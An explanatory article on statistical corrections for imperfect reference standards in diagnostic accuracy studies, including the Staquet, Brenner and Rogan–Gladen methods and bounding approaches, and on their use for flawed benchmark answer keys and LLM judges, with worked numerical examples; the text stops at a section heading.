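# Correcting for imperfect reference standards: methods from diagnostic test research and their use in AI evaluation

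## What happens when the reference is sometimes wrong?

A reference standard is the method against which researchers judge a new diagnostic test. For example, they might run a rapid test for an infection and a laboratory culture on the same patients, then report how often the rapid test matched the culture. In doing so, they assume the culture is always right. But many references are sometimes wrong. Cultures miss infections, and specialists who read the same scan disagree. Statisticians call such a reference imperfect, and since the middle of the twentieth century they have worked out how its errors affect a study's results and how far they can correct for them.

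People who evaluate AI systems have the same problem. They score language models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key, and some of the keys contain errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and traced some of the wrong labels to mistakes in older datasets that the builders of later benchmarks had copied. When answers are free text, evaluators often use a second language model to grade them, and that model also makes mistakes.

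### The diagnostic accuracy study

In a diagnostic accuracy study, every participant undergoes both the index test, which is the test under evaluation, and the reference standard. The US FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines the reference standard as the "best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target ...". The best available method can still make many errors.

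The researchers then sort the participants into a table with two rows (index test positive or negative) and two columns (reference positive or negative). If the reference is always right, two fractions from this table describe the test:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly positive cases that the test calls positive.
- **Specificity** is the share of truly negative cases that the test calls negative.

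Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is Youden's J, which is one for a perfect test and zero for a test that carries no information, such as a coin toss. Sensitivity and specificity are appealing partly because neither depends in itself on prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly positive. A test that catches 95% of infections should catch 95% of them whether the infection is rare or common. This holds only when the reference is perfect.

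### Two tasks, in medicine and in AI

An imperfect instrument can spoil two different calculations, and it pays to keep them apart.

The first task is to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of an index test by comparing it with a flawed reference. The second task is to estimate a rate with a flawed test. For example, an epidemiologist wants to know how many people in a town have an infection and uses the test only to count them. The test misses some infected people and wrongly identifies others as infected.

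Both tasks turn up in AI evaluation. When a model takes a benchmark, its answers are the index test and the answer key is the reference standard, so errors in the key raise the first problem. The second arises when a language model, usually called an LLM judge, marks another model's answers right or wrong and the evaluator reports the share marked right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, spell out the correspondence. The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it accepts, its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and the model's true accuracy takes the place of prevalence. On average, then:

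share marked correct = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Their running example is a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. A model that is right half the time scores 60% with this judge, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for every model above that. It also reduces the true 40-point gap between the two models to 24 points.

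*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, contains a real table of this sort. Its authors compared an LLM judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human gradings:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but almost all of the judge's errors were correct answers marked wrong. Its sensitivity was only 85.0%, compared with a specificity of 96.8%, so its labels gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 62.1%, while the human labels gave 72.0%.

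A table like this one is itself a diagnostic accuracy study, with the judge now as the index test. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of clinical language models, for example, lists the LLM judge as the index test and three blinded physicians as the reference standard in its checklist. The first task thus supplies the error rates needed for the second.

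Diagnostic testing and AI evaluation differ in some places. A medical test usually has two possible results, so if the test and the reference are both wrong about a patient, they must agree, and the study counts their shared error as a correct result. On a multiple-choice question with more than two options, a model and an answer key can both be wrong and still differ. Suppose that a key is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the model, and that the model is right on 95%. Its apparent accuracy, meaning the accuracy computed as if the key were always right, is 90.5% on true-or-false questions. On four-option questions it is slightly lower, at 90.3%, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. A flawless model would score 95% on either kind.

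In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare LLM judges to medical reference standards and show where the comparison needs extending. Many judges grade on a scale of several levels, and a judge may make more errors on some models' answers than on others', for instance by favouring its own. If a judge has only two grades, beats chance, and errs at the same rates for every model, its scores will rank the models correctly given enough questions, even if the judge is poor. Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more grades, the true order can be impossible to recover even with unlimited data.

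The analogy between diagnostic testing and AI evaluation is weakest in its assumption that every case has a true answer. A patient either has tuberculosis or doesn't, but Land and Bikel found benchmark items with duplicate options, answers that depend on a convention, and pairs of responses too close to rank. Such items have no single correct answer for the key to record. Medical AI has a related problem. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of systems that look for inflammation at the roots of teeth, distinguishes a reference's accuracy from its construct validity, which is whether the label refers to what the model is supposed to detect. Expert marks on an X-ray are a fair reference for a model that finds dark patches on X-rays, but a weaker one for a model that is supposed to detect disease.

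### Apparent sensitivity and specificity

To work out how a flawed reference affects the first task, we need an assumption about how its errors relate to those of the index test. The simplest is conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true status, an error by one test does not change the chance of an error by the other. If the reference misses an infected patient, the index test is no more likely than usual to miss that patient too. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) calls the assumption reasonable when, for example, the two tests work by different mechanisms.

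Write p for prevalence, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and mark the index test with I and the reference with R. A case can enter the reference-positive column by two routes. It may be truly positive and the reference catches it, which happens for a share p × Se_R of all cases. Or it may be truly negative and the reference gets it wrong, which adds (1 − p) × (1 − Sp_R). The index test calls a fraction Se_I of the first group positive, and a fraction 1 − Sp_I of the second. Dividing the cases that both call positive by all the cases in the column gives

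apparent sensitivity = [p × Se_R × Se_I + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp_R) × (1 − Sp_I)] / [p × Se_R + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp_R)]

and the same reasoning for the reference-negative column gives

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp_R × Sp_I + p × (1 − Se_R) × (1 − Se_I)] / [(1 − p) × Sp_R + p × (1 − Se_R)]

These are the relations that Sherwin derives, in different notation.

Now take 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition. The index test has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The reference has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. That is a respectable reference, right about 972 people in 1,000. It catches 90 of the 100 true cases and wrongly adds 18 of the 900 healthy people, so it calls 108 positive. Among the 90 the index test is positive for 85.5, and among the 18 for 0.9, which makes 86.4 (these are expected numbers, hence the fractions). The full table looks like this:

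| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | 86.4 | 53.6 | 140 |
| Index test negative | 21.6 | 838.4 | 860 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The index test's apparent sensitivity is 86.4/108, or 80.0%, although its true sensitivity is 95%. Its apparent specificity is 838.4/892, or 94.0%. Only 4.5 of its 21.6 apparent misses are real. The other 17.1 are healthy people whom the reference misclassified as ill and the index test correctly classified as healthy.

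The totals also illustrate the second task. The true prevalence is 10%, but someone who counted cases with the reference would report 10.8%, and someone who used the index test would report 14.0%.

Why is sensitivity hit so much harder than specificity here? A little algebra turns the two formulas into a more readable form:

apparent sensitivity = Se_I − J_I × (share of reference positives that are false)

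apparent specificity = Sp_I − J_I × (share of reference negatives that are false)

In the example, 18 of the 108 reference positives are false, a sixth of them, and so sensitivity loses a sixth of 90 points. Only 10 of the 892 reference negatives are false, and specificity loses about one point. What counts is how badly errors contaminate each column, and that depends on prevalence. Here are the same two tests in populations where the condition is rarer or more common:

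| Prevalence | False share of reference positives | Apparent sensitivity | False share of reference negatives | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 80.0% | 1.1% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 93.0% | 9.3% | 86.7% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 47.9% | 51.9% |

Both tests are equally good in every row. When the condition is rare, the reference's false positives outnumber the true cases, and the index test seems to miss most of the cases it should find. When the condition is common, its apparent specificity drops sharply instead. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, finds the same pattern in simulations and warns against treating sensitivity, specificity or J as independent of prevalence when the reference is imperfect. Two studies of the same test, using the same reference, can therefore report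 very different accuracy only because they recruited populations with different prevalence.

### Why a better test looks worse

If the index test in the example were perfect, its apparent sensitivity would be 90/108, or 83.3%, because it would disagree with the reference about all 18 false alarms. A test that copied the reference, mistakes included, would get 100%. Once a new test is better than its reference, any further improvement on the cases that the reference gets wrong lowers its apparent accuracy.

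*Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives a hypothetical case of 200 people, 100 of whom are ill. The reference detects 80 of the 100 and the new test detects 95, and neither produces any false positives. The new test's true specificity is therefore 100%, but it appears to be 84% when measured against the reference, because 19 of the 20 patients the reference missed are counted as the new test's false positives.

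A real example comes from 320 patients in northeast Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Measured against culture, an antibody test (an ELISA) had a specificity of 73.1%, and evaluators had discarded it. Lim and colleagues reanalysed the data with a latent class model, a statistical method that treats each patient's true infection status as unobserved. They estimated that culture finds only about 62% of cases and that the antibody test's specificity is about 95%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that culture never gives a false positive. Still, a reference that misses a third or more of cases can make many correct positive results look false.

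Poor agreement in the two-by-two table may mean that the new test is better than its comparator or that it is worse. The FDA guidance states that no statistical solution can determine which, so the answer has to come from information outside the table.

AI benchmarks reached this point when models became about as accurate as the answer keys. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a system picks the dictionary sense of a word in context. They scored the same answers from each system, covering 4,861 items, against three keys: the original, a published revision, and their own further revision by professional lexicographers. GPT-5.5 scored 85.4% on the original key, 91.8% on the published revision and 95.6% on the latest. SANDWiCH, a specialised system, fell from 86.6% to 86.1% to 85.2%. It ranked first of the eleven systems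 on the original key and sixth on the latest.

These gains may be overstated. The lexicographers reviewed only items where a panel that included GPT-5.5 had disputed the key, so they had more chances to overturn the key in that model's favour than against it. The direction of the change still looks sound, because Claude Fable 5, which came out after the panel had finished, gained 3.3 points on the last revision, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

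### When test and reference share their errors

Everything so far assumes conditional independence, under which an imperfect reference makes any informative test look worse than it is. Errors that the test and the reference share instead raise the test's apparent accuracy.

In the same example of 1,000 people, the two tests could have the same four error rates but make mistakes that overlap as much as possible. The 5 ill people whom the index test misses would all be among the 10 whom the reference misses, and the reference's 18 false positives would all be among the index test's 45. The index test would then be positive for all 108 people whom the reference calls positive, so its apparent sensitivity would be 100%. Its apparent specificity would be 860/892, or 96.4%. When the errors were independent, apparent sensitivity was 80%, but the index test's true sensitivity is 95% in both cases.

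With a weaker test, apparent accuracy depends more on whether the test's errors are correlated with the reference's. Foody considers 1,000 cases at 10% prevalence, with a classifier that has 80% sensitivity and specificity and a reference that has 90% of each. The classifier's apparent sensitivity is 50% if the errors are independent and 94% if they are correlated. In another simulation, Foody scores a coin-tossing classifier against a reference that shares its errors and is wrong 30% of the time. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary measure that should be zero for a coin toss, is as high as 0.65.

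Errors overlap when two tests rely on the same evidence. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015), blood culture finds only about half of typhoid cases, though it gives practically no false positives. If a new test truly found 80% of cases and its misses were unrelated to those of culture, it would appear 80% sensitive against culture, which is correct. If the same test detected the bacteria themselves, as culture does, and so found every case that culture finds, it would appear 100% sensitive. Storey and colleagues think a new typhoid test is unlikely to be wholly unrelated to the tests in its reference.

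*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that language models' errors overlap. If two models both get a question wrong and choose randomly among its three wrong options, they will give the same answer a third of the time. Averaged over pairs of 71 models, they did so about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Kim and colleagues then used single models as the answer key for the others and found both of the biases described in this section. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it gave them no credit for correct answers to questions it had wrong itself.

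Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put bounds on the effect of overlapping errors. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent and 5% when their errors overlap fully. Where a pair falls in this tenfold range can't be determined from the models' individual error rates.

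A written answer key can share errors with a model too. Land and Bikel checked how often models agree with answers in the key that their method had flagged as wrong. One reward model, which scores responses for use in training, agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect that the benchmark's data leaked into the model's training or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but say they cannot tell which from the responses alone. Either way, the errors in the key raise this model's score and lower its peers' scores.

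So an evaluator who knows only that the reference is imperfect can't tell whether the test is better or worse than it looks. It is better if its errors are independent of the reference's errors, and worse if the two are strongly correlated. At some level of correlation in between, the biases cancel.

### Four families of remedy

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles and sorts the methods into four groups by what the researcher has to work with. The first group adjusts for unchecked cases when a trustworthy reference exists but only some participants underwent it. The second applies algebraic corrections when the reference is imperfect but its error rates are known. The third is for when there are several imperfect tests, and researchers can combine them by a fixed rule into a composite reference standard, convene an expert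 panel or fit a latent class model. The review also places discrepant analysis, which rechecks only the disagreements, in this group, but advises against it because its estimates are biased. The fourth group contains other approaches, such as reporting how well two tests agree without claiming which is right.

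## Can a test's accuracy be recovered if the reference's error rates are known?

A test's accuracy can be recovered if its errors are independent of the reference's errors and the evaluator accurately knows the reference's sensitivity and specificity. The formulas for apparent accuracy use the true error rates to calculate the expected two-by-two table. A correction reverses this calculation, using the observed table to find the test's true error rates.

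John Gart and Alfred Buck published such a correction in 1966, and Maurice Staquet and colleagues published another in 1981. Umemneku Chikere (2020) shows algebraically in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance* that the two are the same formula. Staquet's version is easier to use because it takes the counts straight from the table.

### The Gart–Buck and Staquet correction

In the earlier 1,000-person table, 108 people tested positive on the reference, 140 on the index test, and 86.4 on both. Suppose an evaluator knows that the reference has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, but not who is really ill.

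The evaluator first works out how many people are ill. If nobody were, the reference would still call 2% of the 1,000 positive, which is 20 people. It actually called 108 positive, or 88 more. Each ill person raises the expected count by 0.88, because the reference calls 90% of ill people positive but only 2% of healthy people. So there must be 88/0.88 = 100 ill people. (This step on its own is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of prevalence.)

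The same reasoning applies to the 140 people whom the index test called positive. If they were all healthy, the reference would call 2.8 of them positive. It called 86.4 positive, which is 83.6 more. Dividing 83.6 by 0.88 gives 95, so the index test found 95 of the 100 ill people. This step assumes conditional independence, meaning that the reference makes errors at its usual rates among the people whom the index test called positive.

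The 0.88 cancels when one number is divided by the other, which leaves

corrected sensitivity = [both positive − (1 − Sp_R) × index positives] / [reference positives − (1 − Sp_R) × everyone]

In the example this is (86.4 − 2.8)/(108 − 20) = 83.6/88, or 95%. The formula for specificity is the mirror image:

corrected specificity = [both negative − (1 − Se_R) × index negatives] / [reference negatives − (1 − Se_R) × everyone]

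which gives (838.4 − 86)/(892 − 100) = 752.4/792, also 95%. The correction has recovered both true values from a table in which the test's sensitivity appeared to be 80%.

### Why one percentage point matters

Suppose the evaluator assumes that the reference's specificity is 97% when it is actually 98%. The corrected sensitivity becomes (86.4 − 4.2)/(108 − 30) = 82.2/78, or 105%, which is impossible. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 99%, the corrected sensitivity is 85/98, or 87%. This value is possible but 8 points too low, and the evaluator can't detect the error from the result alone.

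The trouble is in the denominator, which is the number of reference positives minus the number of false alarms to expect if everyone were healthy. One percentage point of specificity is worth 10 people there, compared with only 1.4 in the numerator. When the condition is rare, the denominator is a small difference between two larger numbers. Here is the corrected sensitivity for the same two tests at three levels of prevalence:

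| Prevalence | Specificity taken as 97% | Taken as 98% (correct) | Taken as 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −647.5% | 95% | 47.6% |
| 10% | 105.4% | 95% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 96.0% | 95% | 94.0% |

The corrected specificity varies much less in the 10% example, because its denominator is 792. It is 96.3% if the evaluator assumes the reference's sensitivity is 80%, and 94.0% if the evaluator assumes it is 100%. Each formula uses only one of the reference's two error rates, so for a rare condition the evaluator needs to know the reference's specificity more precisely than its sensitivity.

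The reference's error rates are hard to establish in practice, because measuring them usually takes a second reference, which has error rates of its own. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, suggests some ways out of this regress, such as autopsies, biopsies and laboratory trials on prepared samples. Obradović also points out that researchers who skip the correction make a stronger assumption about the error rates, namely that both are zero.

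Researchers often borrow the rates from an earlier study. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalyse a study of 261 patients with HIV that compared anal cytology, which looks for abnormal cells, with punch biopsy. The original researchers took the biopsy's sensitivity (74%) and specificity (91%) from a study of biopsies at colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. With these figures, the correction raises the sensitivity of cytology from 65% to 89%. With the same data, the corrected sensitivity would be 99.7% if the biopsy's specificity were really 89%, and 81.5% if it were 93%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated as if the borrowed specificity were exact, runs from 79% to 95%, so uncertainty of two points in that specificity matters about as much here as the sampling error.

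### Brenner's method and a comparison by simulation

Hermann Brenner proposed a different correction in 1996, with one pair of formulas for independent errors and another for positively correlated errors. As Umemneku Chikere and colleagues state it, the first formula for sensitivity is

[both positive × Se_R + (index positive, reference negative) × (1 − Sp_R)] / [reference positives × Se_R + reference negatives × (1 − Sp_R)]

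This formula has the same form as the one for apparent sensitivity, but uses the observed table instead of the true one. So it seems to apply the reference's errors a second time instead of removing them. On the 1,000-person table, it gives a sensitivity of 68.5%, which is further from the true 95% than the uncorrected 80%.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared Brenner's formula with Staquet's on simulated data for which they knew the index test's true accuracy. They drew 200 random samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000 people, with prevalence at 30%. The reference was more accurate than the index test in one scenario, less accurate in another, and equally accurate in a third. Staquet's formula gave estimates close to the true values in all three, although it needed samples of more than about 200 people when the index test was more accurate than the reference. Brenner's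 formula underestimated sensitivity by more than 10 percentage points throughout and did worse than making no correction.

They then varied prevalence from 0 to 100%. Staquet's correction stayed roughly unbiased over most of the range, but below 10% and above 90% it could produce impossible values. At prevalences of 1% and 2%, the average corrected sensitivity was over four trillion. The reference in this simulation had 90% specificity. In a sample of 1,000 people at 1% prevalence, 108 people should test positive on the reference, just 8 more than if nobody were ill, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 10. So even when the reference's error rates are known perfectly, the correction's denominator is almost exactly zero in some samples.

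The correction also produced impossible values on real data. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues applied it to two fluorescence devices for finding tooth decay in children, with visual inspection as the reference. For deep decay, which inspection found in about 5% of teeth, the devices' corrected sensitivities were 104% and 109%. For early decay, the estimated prevalence was 120%. Inspection had called 92% of the teeth positive, but its published sensitivity was only 79.6%, so it should have called no more than about 80% positive even if every tooth were decayed. The published error rates probably didn't fit these teeth or these examiners.

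Both corrections also failed when the simulated errors were correlated. In one scenario, the index test had 80% sensitivity and specificity, and the reference had 90% of each. The two tests were both correct for 77% of ill people, rather than the 72% expected if their errors were independent, and their errors overlapped to the same degree among healthy people. At 50% prevalence, the index test would have an apparent sensitivity of 84% in a large sample. Staquet's correction raises this to 92.5%, although the true sensitivity is 80%, because it assumes that the reference has made the test look worse than it is. At 30% prevalence, the corrected figure is 100.8%.

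When the errors fully overlap, as in the earlier 1,000-person example, Staquet's formula gives a sensitivity of 119.5%. Brenner's formula for correlated errors gives 109.4%, which is slightly better but still impossible.

An evaluator who gets an impossible result at least knows that something is wrong, though not whether the cause is chance, a wrong error rate or correlated errors. Correlated errors can also give a believable but wrong result. Storey and colleagues calculate that the typhoid test described earlier, which truly finds 80% of cases, would appear 96% sensitive if its errors among ill people had a correlation of 0.4 with the reference's. Because they assume the reference has perfect specificity, Staquet's formula subtracts nothing, and the corrected sensitivity is also 96%.

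### Bounds when the errors may be related

An evaluator who doesn't know how the errors are related can still calculate lower and upper limits for the index test's accuracy. In *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference*, Emerson, Waikar and colleagues (2018) did this while evaluating a marker for acute kidney injury. Their method requires the reference's sensitivity and specificity.

In the 1,000-person table, the evaluator knows from the reference's error rates that the reference's 108 positives consist of 90 ill people and 18 healthy people. The index test was positive for 86.4 of the 108. If those 86.4 include all 18 healthy people, 68.4 are ill, and if they include none, all 86.4 are ill. The reference also missed 10 ill people. The index test was positive for 53.6 of the people the reference called negative, and these could include anywhere from none to all of the 10. So the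 index test found between 68.4 and 96.4 of the 100 ill people.

The index test's sensitivity is therefore between 68.4% and 96.4%, and by the same reasoning, its specificity is between 92.0% and 95.2%. The highest possible sensitivity goes with the highest possible specificity, because the index test was positive for 140 people and each additional ill person among them means one fewer healthy person. Obradović proves that these limits are the narrowest the data allow without further assumptions.

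A range of 28 points isn't much use for deciding whether to adopt a test, and it gets wider if the evaluator is unsure of the reference's error rates. If we know only that the reference's specificity is between 97% and 99%, the index test's sensitivity could be anywhere from 65.9% to 100%. Emerson and colleagues found that the limits are informative for some data and very wide for others.

They are informative in Obradović's main example. BinaxNOW is a rapid antigen test for COVID-19, and its authorisation study compared it with PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, in 460 people with symptoms. PCR was positive for 117 people, and the rapid test was positive for 99 of them. That is an apparent sensitivity of 84.6%, so the rapid test seemed to miss 15.4% of infections.

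Based on earlier research, Obradović assumes that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. Under that assumption, 130 people in the study were infected, and PCR missed 13 of them. The rapid test was positive for only 5 of the people whom PCR called negative, so it caught at most 5 of those 13. In total, it caught between 99 and 104 of the 130, a sensitivity between 76% and 80%. Its true miss rate is therefore between 20% and 24%, higher than the apparent 15.4%. These figures ignore sampling error, but Obradović also tests the apparent sensitivity and specificity together and rejects them at the 5% level.

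If the assumptions about PCR are right, the same numbers rule out independent errors. With independent errors, the rapid test should have caught about 11 of the 13 infections that PCR missed. Applied to this table, Staquet's correction leaves the sensitivity at 84.6% but gives an impossible specificity of 101.8%. An obvious reason for shared errors is that both tests use swabs, usually from the same place, and neither can find virus that the swab didn't pick up.

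When there is a reason like this, an evaluator can add an assumption to narrow the range. Obradović defines a "tendency to wrongly agree" as the index test being wrong at least half the time when the reference is wrong. For 877 people without symptoms in a second BinaxNOW study, assuming this tendency for infected people narrows the range for sensitivity from 62–71% to 62–67%. But if the assumption is false, the narrower range can exclude the true value. In the 1,000-person example, the errors are independent, so the index test rarely repeats the reference's errors. Anyone who assumed a tendency to wrongly agree there, for both ill and healthy people, would conclude that the sensitivity is at most 82.4%, when it is 95%.

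### Correcting a benchmark score

The corresponding correction for an AI benchmark is simpler, because evaluators usually want one overall accuracy and not separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that the questions are true-or-false and that the answer key is right with probability r, whether or not the model is right. The model gets a point when it and the key are both right, and also when both are wrong:

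score = true accuracy × r + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − r)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (score + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

For the earlier model that scored 90.5% on a key that is 95% right, this gives 0.855/0.9, or 95%. If each question has k options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, (1 − r)/(k − 1) replaces 1 − r in the equation for the score.

An error in r affects this correction much less than an error in specificity affects the medical one. The corrected accuracy is 96.0% if the evaluator assumes the key is 94% right, and 94.0% if the evaluator assumes it is 96% right. The denominator is about 0.9 either way, and it doesn't shrink when one kind of answer is rare. But an error of one point can still matter when the best models are only a point apart, or when the question is whether a model has any errors left to fix.

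The bigger problem is the assumption that the key and the model make errors independently. Ambiguous or trick questions may mislead both the person who wrote the key and the model. The formula offers one check. A flawless model would score exactly r, the key's accuracy, so if a model scores clearly above the evaluator's estimate of r, either the key is more accurate than the evaluator thought or the model shares its errors.

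Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) report figures that make this check possible in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They trained a small language model to grade answers as correct or incorrect. A much larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, produced about a million training labels as well as the test labels. To validate these synthetic labels, 11 people labelled 3,212 answers and agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of them.

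The researchers then wanted to estimate how often the small grader would agree with humans. With r as the rate at which Nemotron agrees with humans, they used

accuracy against humans = (2r − 1) × accuracy against Nemotron + 1 − r

This formula is the equation for the score with the observed accuracy in place of the true accuracy. It therefore moves the estimate towards 50%, whereas the standard correction moves it away. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the small grader matched Nemotron on 99.7% of answers, and Nemotron matched humans on 96.9%. From these figures, the formula gives the small grader an accuracy of 96.6% against humans, while the standard correction gives 103%.

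The two formulas make different independence assumptions. The standard correction assumes that the grader is right equally often whether or not Nemotron is right. If so, the grader should nearly always disagree with Nemotron where Nemotron is wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead assume that the grader copies Nemotron equally often whether or not Nemotron is right, and they say this fits what they observed. Their assumption is more natural for a grader trained on Nemotron's labels.

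One impossible figure could be due to chance, since 3,212 human labels over 15 benchmarks is only about 200 for each. But the grader also matched Nemotron more often than Nemotron matched humans on three of the other five multiple-choice benchmarks. The training is not the whole explanation either, because Gemma-3 12B, a general-purpose model that the researchers used as a judge without training it on these labels, also matched Nemotron on 99.7% of ARC-Easy answers.

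Some of the disagreements may not be Nemotron's errors. The researchers attributed 19% of them to humans misreading an answer and 17% to Nemotron misreading one, and they judged that either label was reasonable for another 33%. If the models were right and the humans wrong, the human labels are an imperfect reference, and if the models were all wrong together, their errors are correlated. In both cases, an evaluator can't correct for the 3.1% of disagreements on ARC-Easy as if they were random noise.

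The bounding approach gives a narrow range here because the grader almost always agreed with Nemotron. The grader differed from Nemotron on 0.3% of answers, and Nemotron differed from humans on 3.1%. If these two sets of answers don't overlap, the grader differs from humans on 3.4%. If the 0.3% all fall within the 3.1%, it differs on 2.8%. So its agreement with humans on ARC-Easy is between 96.6% and 97.2%, apart from sampling error, with no assumption about how the errors are related. For the model that scored 90.5% on a key that is 95% right, the range is much wider, from 85.5% to 95.5%.

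The direction of the bias depends on how the model answers the questions where the key is wrong. The model's score is too low if it gives the true answer more often than it repeats the key's error, and too high if it repeats the error more often. On true-or-false questions, the score is unbiased when the model repeats the error on half of these questions, and one half is also the threshold in Obradović's definition of a tendency to wrongly agree.

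Suppose that a key is right on 95% of true-or-false questions. A model gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right and repeats the key's error on 60% of the others. Its true accuracy is 92.3%, but it scores 93.3% against the key, and the correction raises that score to 98.1%. The correction therefore increases the overestimate from one point to nearly six. The reward model that agreed with 78% of the labels Land and Bikel flagged as wrong is well past the break-even point on those items, so this correction would make its score less accurate.

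## How is a rate counted with a flawed test corrected?

Staquet's correction begins by estimating how many people are ill, and often a researcher wants only that number. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave a formula to correct it.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

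On average, the rate of positive tests mixes true and false positives in the same way as the share of answers that an LLM judge marks correct:

observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If nobody is ill, the observed rate equals the false positive rate, which is 1 − specificity. If everybody is ill, it equals the sensitivity. Between these two ends it rises in a straight line, so the prevalence is the fraction of the way that the observed rate lies from one end to the other:

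prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 1,000-person example, the reference's observed rate of 10.8% is 8.8 points above the bottom of its range, which runs from 2% to 90%. Dividing 8.8 by the range's width of 88 points gives the true prevalence of 10%. The index test's observed rate of 14.0% is 9 points above the bottom of its range, which runs from 5% to 95%, and dividing 9 by 90 also gives 10%.

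The formula uses only one test, so it does not require assuming conditional independence. But the test's sensitivity and specificity must hold for the people in the survey. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest that the biggest barrier to using the estimator is a lack of suitable figures for sensitivity and specificity.

The estimator is more stable than the correction for a test's sensitivity, whose denominator shrinks when the condition is rare. The estimator's denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.88 for the reference at every prevalence. If the reference's specificity is 98% but an evaluator assumes 97% or 99%, the estimated prevalence is 9.0% or 11.0%, respectively. The same errors gave a corrected sensitivity of 105% or 87%.

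### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Researchers usually estimate the two error rates from validation samples, which are groups of people whose true status they already know. The corrected prevalence then inherits sampling error from three places, and Rogan and Gladen's variance formula has a term for each:

variance = [A(1 − A)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / J²

A is the observed rate among the n people surveyed, and p is the corrected prevalence. Sensitivity is estimated from the m people known to be ill, and specificity from the r people known to be healthy.

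The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the survey. The second is the sampling error in sensitivity, multiplied by p² because sensitivity affects results only for the ill. The third is the sampling error in specificity, multiplied by (1 − p)² because specificity affects results only for the healthy. When a condition is rare, almost everyone is healthy, so the error in sensitivity adds very little and nearly all of the error in specificity remains.

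All three are divided by J² because the correction expands the range of observed rates to the full range of prevalence. With the reference in the example, 88 points of observed rate correspond to 100 points of prevalence, so every error grows by a factor of 1/0.88. With a poor test whose J is 0.2, errors grow fivefold, and a survey would need 25 times as many people to compensate, even if the test's error rates were known exactly.

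Suppose the reference's error rates were estimated from validation samples of 200 ill and 200 healthy people. The standard error of the corrected 10% is then 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 if the rates were known exactly. Uncertainty about specificity adds about 18 times as much to the variance as uncertainty about sensitivity. Testing more people in the survey cannot reduce the standard error below 1.0 percentage points, because the validation samples alone contribute that much.

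Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to data from East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the estimate's variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 32 uninfected women. If none of them had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been −1.0%.

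### Rates close to the false positive rate

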